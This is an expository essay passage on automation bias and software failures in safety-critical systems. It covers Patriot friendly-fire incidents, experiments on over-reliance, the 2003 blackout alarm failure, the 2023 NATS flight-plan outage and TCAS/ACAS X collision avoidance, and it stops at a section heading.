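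The crew sent an IFF query and received no answer. The Tornado's IFF equipment had probably lost power, and the cockpit might not have shown the failure. All coalition aircraft also carried a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to use it. The missing answer must have seemed to confirm that the object was hostile. But the computer had already used the lack of an answer, among other criteria, to classify the object as a missile, so the check added little independent evidence.

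The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had no wider picture of the aircraft around them, which the inquiry thought would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly. They had about one minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

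The crew could have died if they had waited and the symbol had represented a real anti-radiation missile, so waiting looks like the obvious choice only in hindsight. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes.

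### The F/A-18

After this accident, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby so that people could take a second look at each target before firing. The computer could stay in automatic mode, in which it fires at a target unless an operator stops it, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

In April 2003, the Patriot system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns for the Army, attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) reports that the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with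 its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

This was partly mode confusion, which pilots also experience. The same order prepared a launcher in one mode and fired it in another, and the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot. The standby rule was meant to give people more control over firing, but because of it, an order to get ready caused a launch.

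The official finding differs slightly from Hawley's account. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to Central Command, operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. According to Hawley, there was no missile, and the crew probably never knew they had engaged an aircraft. Either way, agreement between the batteries would have been poor evidence of a missile, because operators who rely on similar equipment can all be misled by the same fault.

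### How rare errors became a large share of the shots

*Patriot System Performance* (2005), a report by the Pentagon's advisory Defense Science Board, describes Patriot's missile defence as a substantial success. Over 30 days, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same period.

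Patriots therefore shot down roughly one friendly flight in every 20,500. Yet two of their 11 engagements, about 18%, hit friendly aircraft, while the other nine were correct. A crew that knew only how rarely Patriot misidentified aircraft could be far too confident when a hostile symbol appeared. The alarm that is right in 99% of checks can mislead people in the same way.

The panel wanted operators to have more control. It criticised a design in which the system worked largely automatically and crews learned to trust the software. That design suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The panel also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

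### Hawley's case against uncritical trust

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and warned about relying on its automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, among friendly aircraft, where classifying targets is much harder. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its view after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles that arrived too fast for operators to handle each step themselves.

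Hawley says the Army then reduced its crews' experience and training, and taught them to trust the system without question. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever power the crew has to intervene.

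Hawley wanted crews to learn from experience when to trust the system and when to look more closely. That requires long practice on difficult cases, but the Army had mostly drilled them in set procedures. Since 2003 its training has included incidents like those in Iraq and has taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that courses were not much longer and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

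He also recognised the opposite danger. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask first, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order did no harm because Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks the more important decisions came years earlier, when the Army and its contractors developed the software. Patriot's developers put off most testing with users until the design was nearly finished and too expensive to change. Hawley makes the same complaint, so the two accounts are compatible. Training may lead crews to trust a system too much, and the system may also need more correction than any crew can provide.

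Ding also describes an earlier disaster, in July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending as if to attack. The display showed the aircraft's altitude but not the rate of change, so operators had to compare successive readings during a battle. An engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s had argued for a rate-of-change indicator and lost. More trust in the machine's data might have saved the airliner, provided the crew could read it correctly.

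Such friendly fire has continued. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 and nearly hit another. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link had been down for about three hours that evening. Navy investigators also blamed insufficient joint training and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

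### Experiments on over-reliance

The Patriot inquiries can show that crews learned to trust the system, but not that different training would have made them hold fire. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, a symbol identifying the aircraft as hostile, and almost no evidence to the contrary. A more sceptical crew might have fired too. Experimenters can give people good evidence against a machine's output and see whether they use it.

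In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with faults, and the volunteers had to catch any it missed. For one group the system caught a constant share of the faults, and for another the share switched between about 88% and 56% every ten minutes.

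Participants with the constant system detected about a third of the faults it missed, while those with the variable system detected about 82%. The difference appeared after roughly 20 minutes. When participants had only the gauges to watch, both groups did very well and the difference vanished. So participants with the constant system missed more faults because they had shifted their attention to their other work, not simply because a steady machine had made them lazy.

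Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared 80 students who did a similar task with or without a computer aid. They told the students that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone misses a problem because the aid gave no warning, and a commission error when someone follows its wrong advice. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59% of the events it was set to miss, while students without it responded correctly to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it.

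These students had much better evidence than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, who had no gauge that was always right. They also had little training and nothing at stake, so the percentages should not be applied to soldiers or reactor crews. The experiment does show that putting the correct reading on the panel may not be enough to prevent mistakes.

Bahner, Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, working in Berlin, published an experiment in 2008 that used a task closer to a control room. In it, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. A computer aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs, and the students could check each diagnosis against other readings. Some students experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while the rest only heard that these could happen.

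Students who had experienced failures checked more of the relevant readings afterwards, though still not all. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five of the 24 students followed it, and those five had generally checked less than the others. These results support the Army's decision to include misclassifications in its training. But most of the students who checked too little still avoided the error, and with 24 people, a difference in checking is easier to detect than a difference in rare mistakes.

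Checking a machine's advice against other readings does not always prevent errors. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found in 2012 that some people who followed wrong advice from an automated aid had opened the readings that contradicted it. Some apparently discounted the readings, and others looked at them without taking them in. A rule that operators must consult a second source can therefore give little protection, even when records show that they followed it. In the same experiments, one failure of the aid changed people's behaviour more than a run of successes did.

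### Is complacency an explanation?

Researchers often call this reduced checking "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004, in *Human Factors and Folk Models*, that the word only renames what it is supposed to explain. An investigator finds that an operator missed a signal, concludes that the operator was complacent, and offers the missed signal as proof. No evidence could refute such an explanation. They also objected that researchers applied the term to situations very different from those in which it had been studied. Dekker made a similar argument in his later study of automation surprises with de Boer.

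Parasuraman and Manzey replied in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, that researchers can measure complacency separately from its results. An operator is complacent if they check the automation less often than some standard requires and this observably affects performance. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias both come largely from how people divide their attention, and that both experts and novices are prone to them.

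The spacecraft experiment answers the charge of circularity well. The researchers knew which readings were needed to verify each diagnosis, and the computer recorded which ones each student opened. They could therefore identify insufficient checking before the aid made a mistake, and some students who checked too little never made an error.

The reply depends on a defensible standard, however, which accident investigators seldom have. If a machine fails once in several thousand cases and the operator has other urgent work, it may be best to check the machine only occasionally. The operator will then miss some failures despite dividing their attention well, and it would be unfair to call them complacent for it.

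The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado are hard to call complacent by Parasuraman and Manzey's definition. They made the IFF check available to them, and they did not have most of the evidence that could have saved the aircraft. The definition may fit the Army better than its crews, because the Army had years of training exercises and warnings from its own researchers to check the system against.

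## Software failures in control rooms: the 2003 blackout and the 2023 UK flight-plan failure

The Patriot crews fired in 2003 because a computer showed them missiles that were not there. In August of that year, operators in an Ohio control room did nothing while their grid failed, because their computer had stopped showing them alarms. The resulting blackout affected about 50 million people. In 2023, by contrast, a British air traffic computer shut itself down within seconds and raised an alarm, but engineers needed hours to find out why.

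### An alarm program that stopped without telling anyone

FirstEnergy, the utility that ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, monitored it with computers that collected readings from power lines and power stations. An alarm program checked the readings and alerted the operators to important changes. On 14 August 2003 the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). The program then got stuck on one event, and new events queued behind it.

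Nothing on the operators' screens showed that the alarms had failed. An alarm system can be designed to report its own failure, but FirstEnergy's was not. Most of the other software was still collecting accurate readings, so if the operators had known about the failure, they could have searched the screens by hand, though slowly. Instead, they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

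At 14:41 the main server running the stuck alarm program failed. A backup server took over all its programs, including that one, and failed 13 minutes later. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds to refresh. Apparently nobody noticed that the pens on the paper charts were drawing flat lines at the last reading.

The servers automatically paged FirstEnergy's computer staff, who did not tell the control room. The staff restarted the main server by 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every program running. The alarm program was running but still stuck. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were coming in again.

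Meanwhile, high-voltage lines were touching trees that had grown too tall. When this happens, protective equipment disconnects the line, or "trips" it, and its power shifts to the remaining lines. The first line to fail for good was carrying only 44% of its rated power.

| Time | On the grid | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:27 | The Star-South Canton line trips and reconnects | The neighbouring utility, AEP, calls about it at 14:32 |
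| 15:05 | The Harding-Chamberlin line fails | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again to confirm the 14:27 trip |
| 15:32 | The Hanna-Juniper line fails | Within four minutes, two power stations, another FirstEnergy control centre and the regional grid coordinator call |
| 15:41 | The Star-South Canton line fails for good | At 15:42 an operator tells the computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
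| 15:45 | Smaller lines are failing one after another | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05 | The Sammis-Star line trips | The failure starts to spread beyond Ohio |

### Why the operators discounted the calls

AEP, which owned the other end of the Star-South Canton line, saw the line trip and called FirstEnergy. FirstEnergy's operators discussed the call and were uneasy about it, but they found no evidence of a trip in their own control room and dropped the matter. AEP called again after its equipment at the site confirmed the trip. The FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms, so he saw no problem. A minute later AEP, misled by FirstEnergy's failed alarms, decided to treat its own correct record as a "fluke".

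The later calls were more urgent but less specific. The operator of the Perry nuclear plant reported a voltage spike and said, "I know something ain't right." FirstEnergy's operators began to agree that something was wrong, but thought it was "somebody else's problem". This was a plausible mistake, because a fault on one company's grid disturbs the voltage on its neighbours' grids. A tree-trimming crew who had watched a line short-circuit through a tree then confused the operators further by naming the wrong line. The operators could see that power was still flowing through the line they named.

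It was reasonable to doubt the first call but not to go on doubting, as a calculation with invented figures shows. Suppose the alarms are dead at one moment in 1,000, and one in ten callers who report a failed line is mistaken. If the alarms are working and none has sounded, the caller must be mistaken. If they are dead, the silence proves nothing. After one call, the odds that the alarms are dead are

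0.001 : (0.999 × 0.1), or about 1 to 100.

So after the first call, the chance that the alarms have failed is still only about 1%. Each further independent call multiplies the odds by ten, raising the chance to about 9% after the second call, 50% after the third and 91% after the fourth. But if the calls reach four different operators who do not tell each other about them, each operator knows about only one call and still has good reason to trust the alarms.

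The task force found that FirstEnergy's operators rarely shared what callers told them. They kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall. One log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or later. The alarms had also failed before, so the operators should have suspected them sooner. If the alarms are down 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, two calls are enough to make an alarm failure as likely as not. In practice, the evidence built up more slowly, because several callers reported only disturbances that a fault on a neighbour's system could have caused.

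The regional coordinator, MISO, had accurate data but missed the first line failure. Its computer reported that switches had opened without identifying the line, so staff would have had to look it up. They discovered the failure that evening, when they went through the records.

The operators could still have prevented the wider blackout by cutting off some customers, which engineers call load shedding. The task force calculated that cutting 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped would have been enough, about 2.4% of the 61,800 megawatts that the blackout affected. FirstEnergy had no automatic system to do this, and its operators did not try to do it by hand.

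*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry body that set grid standards, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and attributes the blackout to decisions by people and organisations. This is fair insofar as FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees, trained its operators for emergencies and installed a warning for when the alarms failed. But a detailed account of the software is still useful because it shows which of those decisions affected what the operators knew about the grid.

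### A fault that took eight weeks to find

The programming fault was a race condition, in which a program's result depends on which of two processes acts first. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) reports that two processes wrote to the same data at the same time, within a window of milliseconds, which corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. The manufacturer, GE Energy, had to search about a million lines of code and took about eight weeks to identify the fault. Its engineers reproduced the failure only after they added delays to slow the program down.

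GE said that its customers had run the software for more than three million hours, or about 340 years of continuous operation, without triggering the fault. That record covers only the conditions that arose during those hours. GE's manager doubted that more testing would have found the fault. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, complained that makers of critical systems ignored a large body of research on how to build reliable software. They may both be right. Ordinary tests can easily miss a fault that occurs only within a window of a few milliseconds, but a design that never lets two processes write to the same data at once prevents this kind of fault without relying on tests to find it.

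No operator could have diagnosed this fault during a shift, but the operators needed to know only that the alarms had stopped. FirstEnergy's computer staff restored the alarms by restarting the whole system early the next morning, weeks before anyone understood why they had failed. A separate program could have alerted the operators by creating a harmless test event every minute and sounding a warning if no alarm appeared. It would have had to check for the alarm itself, because the computer staff's diagnostics checked only that the alarm program was running and so misled them.

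### One flight plan with two places called DVL

NATS runs most air traffic control over the United Kingdom. Before a flight, the airline files a plan that lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, adds more waypoints and sends the plan to the countries concerned. A NATS computer then picks out the British part of the route for the controllers' displays.

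At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, this computer received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which a panel wrote for Britain's aviation regulator, traces what the software did:

1. It looked for the point where the flight would enter UK airspace and found a waypoint called APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point and tried SITET, then ETRAT. Eurocontrol had added both, and neither was in the airline's original plan, so the software rejected them.
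3. It tried the next waypoint, Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, so the software accepted it.
4. The DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The flight would pass it long before it reached Britain, so the software now had an exit that came before the entry.

The software detected that this was impossible and disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup computer took over, processed the same plan with the same software, and disconnected itself too. Both were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

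Duplicate waypoint codes were a familiar problem. By one estimate, more than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another. NATS had specified that the software must handle duplicates, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, missed this requirement when it wrote the program. The software had processed more than 15 million plans successfully because the failure occurred only with an unusual combination of route and waypoints.

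The 2018 version of the software would have kept running. A different check in that version would have caught the nonsensical result, passed the flight plan to a person, and let the software process the others. Frequentis Comsoft left this check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. NATS did not know about the check, or its removal, until tests in June 2024.

### Four hours to reach the right engineer

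NATS has four levels of engineering support, and the duty engineers worked their way up through them.

| Level | Who they are | When they became involved | Time since failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineers on site who cover 50 to 60 systems each | Tried a restart at 08:59 | 27 minutes |
| 2 | Specialists in about five systems each, on call at home that day | First contact at 09:06, on site at 11:47 | 34 minutes, then 3 hours 15 minutes |
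| 3 | Design experts, not normally on call | First contact at 11:53 | 3 hours 21 minutes |
| 4 | The manufacturer | Joined a call at 12:39 | 4 hours 7 minutes |

Restarting the computers did not help. A separate message system kept each incoming plan in a queue until the flight-plan computer had finished processing it, and the computer never finished processing the Paris plan. Each time the engineers reconnected the two systems, the message system sent the plan again and the computer shut down again, as the systems were designed to do.

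The fault log contained a message about the error, but the Level 3 engineer did not recognise it and needed the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, to interpret it. The manufacturer's engineers also understood how the two systems interacted, whereas NATS's engineers mainly knew each system separately. By 12:58 Frequentis Comsoft was telling NATS's engineers how to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

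The 2023 failure is a good argument for Michie's demand that machines give reasons people can follow. The software had shut down because a flight seemed to leave Britain before it arrived there, a reason short enough to fit in one sentence. If the message had given this reason and named the flight, the engineers would probably have looked at the queue much sooner.

Calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, earlier would also have helped. NATS restored the service an hour and 48 minutes after the company joined in. At the same pace, if NATS had called one hour into the failure, it would have restored the service at about 11:20, over an hour before the controllers' stored flight data ran out. This estimate is a little optimistic, because Frequentis Comsoft said NATS's earlier work helped it rule out several causes.

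### Keeping traffic safe by cutting it

The controllers' system held flight data for the next four hours, so their displays did not go blank when the processor stopped. But the data slowly became less accurate as aircraft changed speed or route. Staff could type in about 60 plans an hour, while the computer typically processed 800 in a busy hour. They concentrated on updating the data for aircraft already in the air.

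NATS then reduced traffic to what its staff could manage. From 11:00 it allowed 360 flights an hour through UK airspace. It cut the limit to 60 soon after noon and to 30 at 13:00. It could enforce these limits only by holding aircraft on the ground at European airports, since it could not delay those already flying. NATS began to ease the limits at 15:24 and lifted the last one at 18:03.

The CAA's panel found no reports of safety incidents caused by the failure. However, the failure disrupted more than 700,000 people, and the panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Airlines complained that NATS had warned them too late, and some smaller airports first heard about the problem from the news. NATS worried that warning airlines and airports of every possible problem would cause more disruption than it prevented.

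To work safely, controllers needed to know that the flight-plan processor had stopped, how long their data would stay accurate, and how many aircraft they could handle without the processor. They did not need to know about Devil's Lake. Grid operators have a harder job because they cannot delay electricity use the way controllers can hold aircraft on the ground. The nearest equivalent is shedding load, which cuts people off at once, so operators need strong evidence before they do it. FirstEnergy's operators lost most of that evidence when their computer stopped giving alarms.

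NATS and the panel disagreed about whether the software should have shut down. NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, so it was safest to stop and call an engineer. Frequentis Comsoft added that a missing plan could corrupt later messages that amend it. The panel thought the software should have set the plan aside and continued. The panel's view seems better for a single bad plan, especially since the 2018 version would have set this one aside and continued. The software could also have addressed NATS's concern by setting aside the first few bad plans and shutting down if more arrived.

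### Who has to understand the system

Neither backup helped, because each ran the same software as the computer it replaced and received the same problem. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most safety-critical systems, such as radio and radar, but considers this too expensive for flight plans. A second copy of the same program protects mainly against hardware failures, so an operator who knows only that a backup exists may be overconfident.

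Operators don't need to understand the code if they can tell when the system has failed and know what to do without it. FirstEnergy's design didn't let operators tell a failed alarm program from a healthy grid, because both produced silence. The computer staff on duty knew that the servers had failed, but they didn't know what the operators were missing. Neither group needed expert knowledge of the software to solve this, and a telephone call between them would probably have been enough.

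How quickly someone must understand the code depends on whether a restart clears the fault. In Ohio a full restart did, so GE could take eight weeks to find the cause. In Britain the flight plan that caused the failure remained in the queue after every restart, so engineers had to diagnose the fault while the stored data ran out. For a fault like that, the manufacturer has to be reachable within hours. NATS estimated that keeping Level 2 engineers on site at all times would cost at least £11.5 million a year, but those engineers would still have needed the manufacturer's help with this fault.

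Sometimes the missing knowledge is about how several systems work together. NATS's own investigation called keeping an up-to-date map of its systems "effectively impossible" and classed this as a minor finding, but the CAA's panel thought it was a major one.

A failure in the United States in November 2026 may be another example. On 13 November, radio and radar links became unstable at 17 of the country's 22 centres for high-altitude and long-distance traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 20:15, almost five hours after the trouble began (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). The network contractor, L3Harris (2026), announced on 30 November that two types of router were incompatible and had flooded the network with messages, a problem that years of testing had missed.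 The FAA had not confirmed this when CP24 published *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026).

HPE, which made one of the network's devices, replied that its product had worked exactly as configured (Burke 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Both companies could be right, because two devices can each meet their specification and still fail when connected. In that case, either manufacturer could understand its own product completely and still not predict the fault. The FAA did not need the explanation to keep aircraft safe that afternoon, and it let flights resume 17 days before L3Harris published one.

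## Collision and conflict advice in air traffic control

Pilots on a collision course may have half a minute to act, whereas the engineers who restored Britain's flight-plan computer in 2023 had hours to find out what it had done. If the pilots' collision avoidance system tells them to climb, aviation rules require them to climb at once, even if they cannot see another aircraft and a controller is telling them to descend. This rule is close to the opposite of what Michie wanted, which was for operators to be able to question and refute a machine's decisions. Air traffic controllers also get computer warnings about aircraft on conflicting paths, but these come minutes ahead, and controllers can disagree with any solution the computer proposes.

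### How TCAS chooses an order

TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, is an aircraft computer that works independently of controllers on the ground. It sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically, usually with their altitude. If another aircraft gets too close, TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the pilots look for it and prepare to act. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", which is an order despite its name. The pilots hear "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend", and an instrument shows how fast to do it. At least 25,000 aircraft carry TCAS, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025).

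Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the main steps:

1. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines and estimates when the aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will be. If both figures are small enough, it prepares an order.
2. It works out where a climb or a descent would take its own aircraft, assuming that the pilot needs five seconds to respond. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation.
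3. It picks the gentlest order in that direction that still gives enough separation.

If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems exchange messages so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

A pilot could follow this reasoning on the ground, but not in the few seconds available in flight. The real software also has many extra rules for sensor errors and awkward cases. Katz and colleagues report that engineers find it hard to predict the effect of changing any of these rules.

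Jet traffic has grown eightfold since 1970, while the rate of mid-air collisions has fallen by a factor of nearly 100, to about one per 650 million flight hours. TCAS probably accounts for part of the decline, but radar, training and air traffic control also improved over the same period.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

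| Time | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew begins to descend, and TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the captain obeys |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in |
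| 21:35:24 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

Everyone on both aircraft died. Each aircraft had descended about 1,110 feet in 36 seconds, so if either had stayed at 36,000 feet, the other would have passed more than 1,000 feet below it. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS commands would also have prevented it if both crews had followed them.

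The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, a practice his managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had disabled the visual warning that should have alerted him two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was missing. A controller in Karlsruhe got a warning and tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through. The Zurich controller also had no display of the orders TCAS was giving.

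In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The controller had given a true reason for the descent, that there was crossing traffic, while TCAS had given no reason for the climb. A crew that followed the order whose reason was easier to understand would have chosen the wrong one.

The captain mainly needed to know that when TCAS orders one crew to climb, it normally orders the other to descend. A pilot ordered to climb who remembers this can see why descending is dangerous, without knowing how either computer reached its decision. The crew had taken a TCAS course but had not practised such orders in a simulator. Their manuals were also contradictory, because one passage prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS order, while another called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions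 and presented TCAS as an aid for when the crew had no contact with controllers.

### One order takes priority

Three months after the collision, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever a controller told them, unless doing so would be too dangerous. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets worldwide standards, adopted a clear rule to this effect. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) requires the pilot to "immediately conform", even if a controller has instructed otherwise. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* has the same rule for Britain.

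EUROCONTROL (2007) described a case in which the rule worked. A controller told one airliner to descend and another to climb, while TCAS gave each the opposite instruction. Both crews followed TCAS and told the controller, who gave no further instructions. The aircraft passed 1,080 feet and 1.6 nautical miles apart.

An order from TCAS is useful partly because the other crew can count on it being followed. If each captain obeys only when the order seems sensible, neither knows what the other aircraft will do. A captain with excellent judgement may still cause a collision by doing something that the other crew does not expect and neither computer has predicted. The BFU left pilots the final decision in principle, but pointed out that in such a situation they have no better basis for it than TCAS.

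The rule does not protect a crew if the other crew breaks it, and the Boeing's captain died even though he followed TCAS. The version of TCAS on both aircraft could reverse its orders, but only if the aircraft had moved more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction. Over Überlingen they descended at nearly the same altitude, so TCAS did not reverse its orders. In January 2001, two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller instead of TCAS, and about 100 people were hurt in the last-second manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL counted eight more occurrences of this kind in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen. An improved version of TCAS detects this situation and reverses the order for the crew that is obeying. Europe required it on all large civil aircraft from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

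The improved version also changed the wording of one order. "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" told pilots to climb or descend less steeply, but some did the reverse. A study of French airspace found 15 such mistakes in 2004 and 2005. The new order, "Level off, level off", sometimes requires a bigger change than necessary, but pilots understand it. This is a small version of the sacrifice that Michie and Johnston recommended, although the new order makes clear only what the pilot has to do, not why.

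### A table of costs

By the 2000s TCAS was also giving too many orders. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, reported that most of the orders recorded in the United States came during normal, safe flying. About half involved aircraft that were keeping 500 feet apart vertically by sight, as they were allowed to. Engineers could not easily fix this by adding more rules, so in 2009 the FAA began funding ACAS X, a successor that works differently.

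ACAS X looks up its advice in a large table of numbers, much like Thompson's chess table. Kochenderfer and colleagues helped develop it at Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The engineers give a computer a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, with probabilities for how quickly a pilot will respond and where each aircraft will be a second later. They also give it a list of penalties, which are very high for a near collision and low for disturbing a crew with an order, with a separate penalty for reversing or strengthening an order. The computer then finds the action with the lowest expected penalty in every situation.

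The computer does this by dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of possible collision. The penalty for each situation at that moment is known. One step earlier, the computer considers each possible action. It averages the penalties of the situations the action might lead to, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the penalty for the action itself. It records the action with the lowest total, along with that total, and uses the recorded totals to calculate the step before.

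Suppose, with invented figures, that a collision carries a penalty of 100 and each step during which an order is in force carries a penalty of 10. Two aircraft will meet in two steps, and they collide if they are then at the same height. Without an order, our aircraft has a 50% chance of staying at its height, a 25% chance of drifting one level up and a 25% chance of drifting one level down. If ordered to climb, it has an 80% chance of rising one level and otherwise stays where it is.

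Suppose the aircraft are level with one step left. Giving no advice has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 100 = 50. Ordering a climb has an expected penalty of 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30, so the table records a climb. If our aircraft is one level above the other, the penalty for a climb is only 10, because no collision can follow.

With two steps left and the aircraft level, the costs are:

- no order: 0.5 × 30 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 = 20
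- climb: 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 24

The cheapest action is to wait.

| Steps left | Position of our aircraft | Cost of no order | Cost of a climb | Entry in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Level with the other | 20 | 24 | No order |
| 2 | One level above | 12.5 | 12 | Climb |
| 2 | Two levels above | 2.5 | 10 | No order |
| 1 | Level with the other | 50 | 30 | Climb |
| 1 | One level above | 25 | 10 | Climb |
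| 1 | Two levels above | 0 | 10 | No order |

When our aircraft is below the other one, the same figures apply to a descent. When the two are level, a climb and a descent have the same figures, so the computer needs a rule to choose between them.

The system gives no order when the aircraft are at exactly the same height, although it gives one when they are slightly apart. It waits because half the time the aircraft will drift apart by the next step, and it will then be clear which way to go. Kochenderfer and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of ACAS X, and it surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Plotting part of the table as a map of heights and times made it possible to explain the pattern, but a pilot in the middle of an encounter would have no time to do that.

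The 2012 version of the ACAS X table covered up to 10 million situations and needed about ten minutes of computing on a desktop machine and 300 megabytes of memory. In flight, ACAS X estimates once a second where the aircraft might be and how likely each possibility is. It allows for sensor errors by using those probabilities when it looks up the table.

The table is the best possible one only for the model and penalties that the engineers chose. If they underestimate how often pilots ignore orders, the computer will still produce a table, and no one will be able to tell from its numbers that it is wrong.

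### Testing the table

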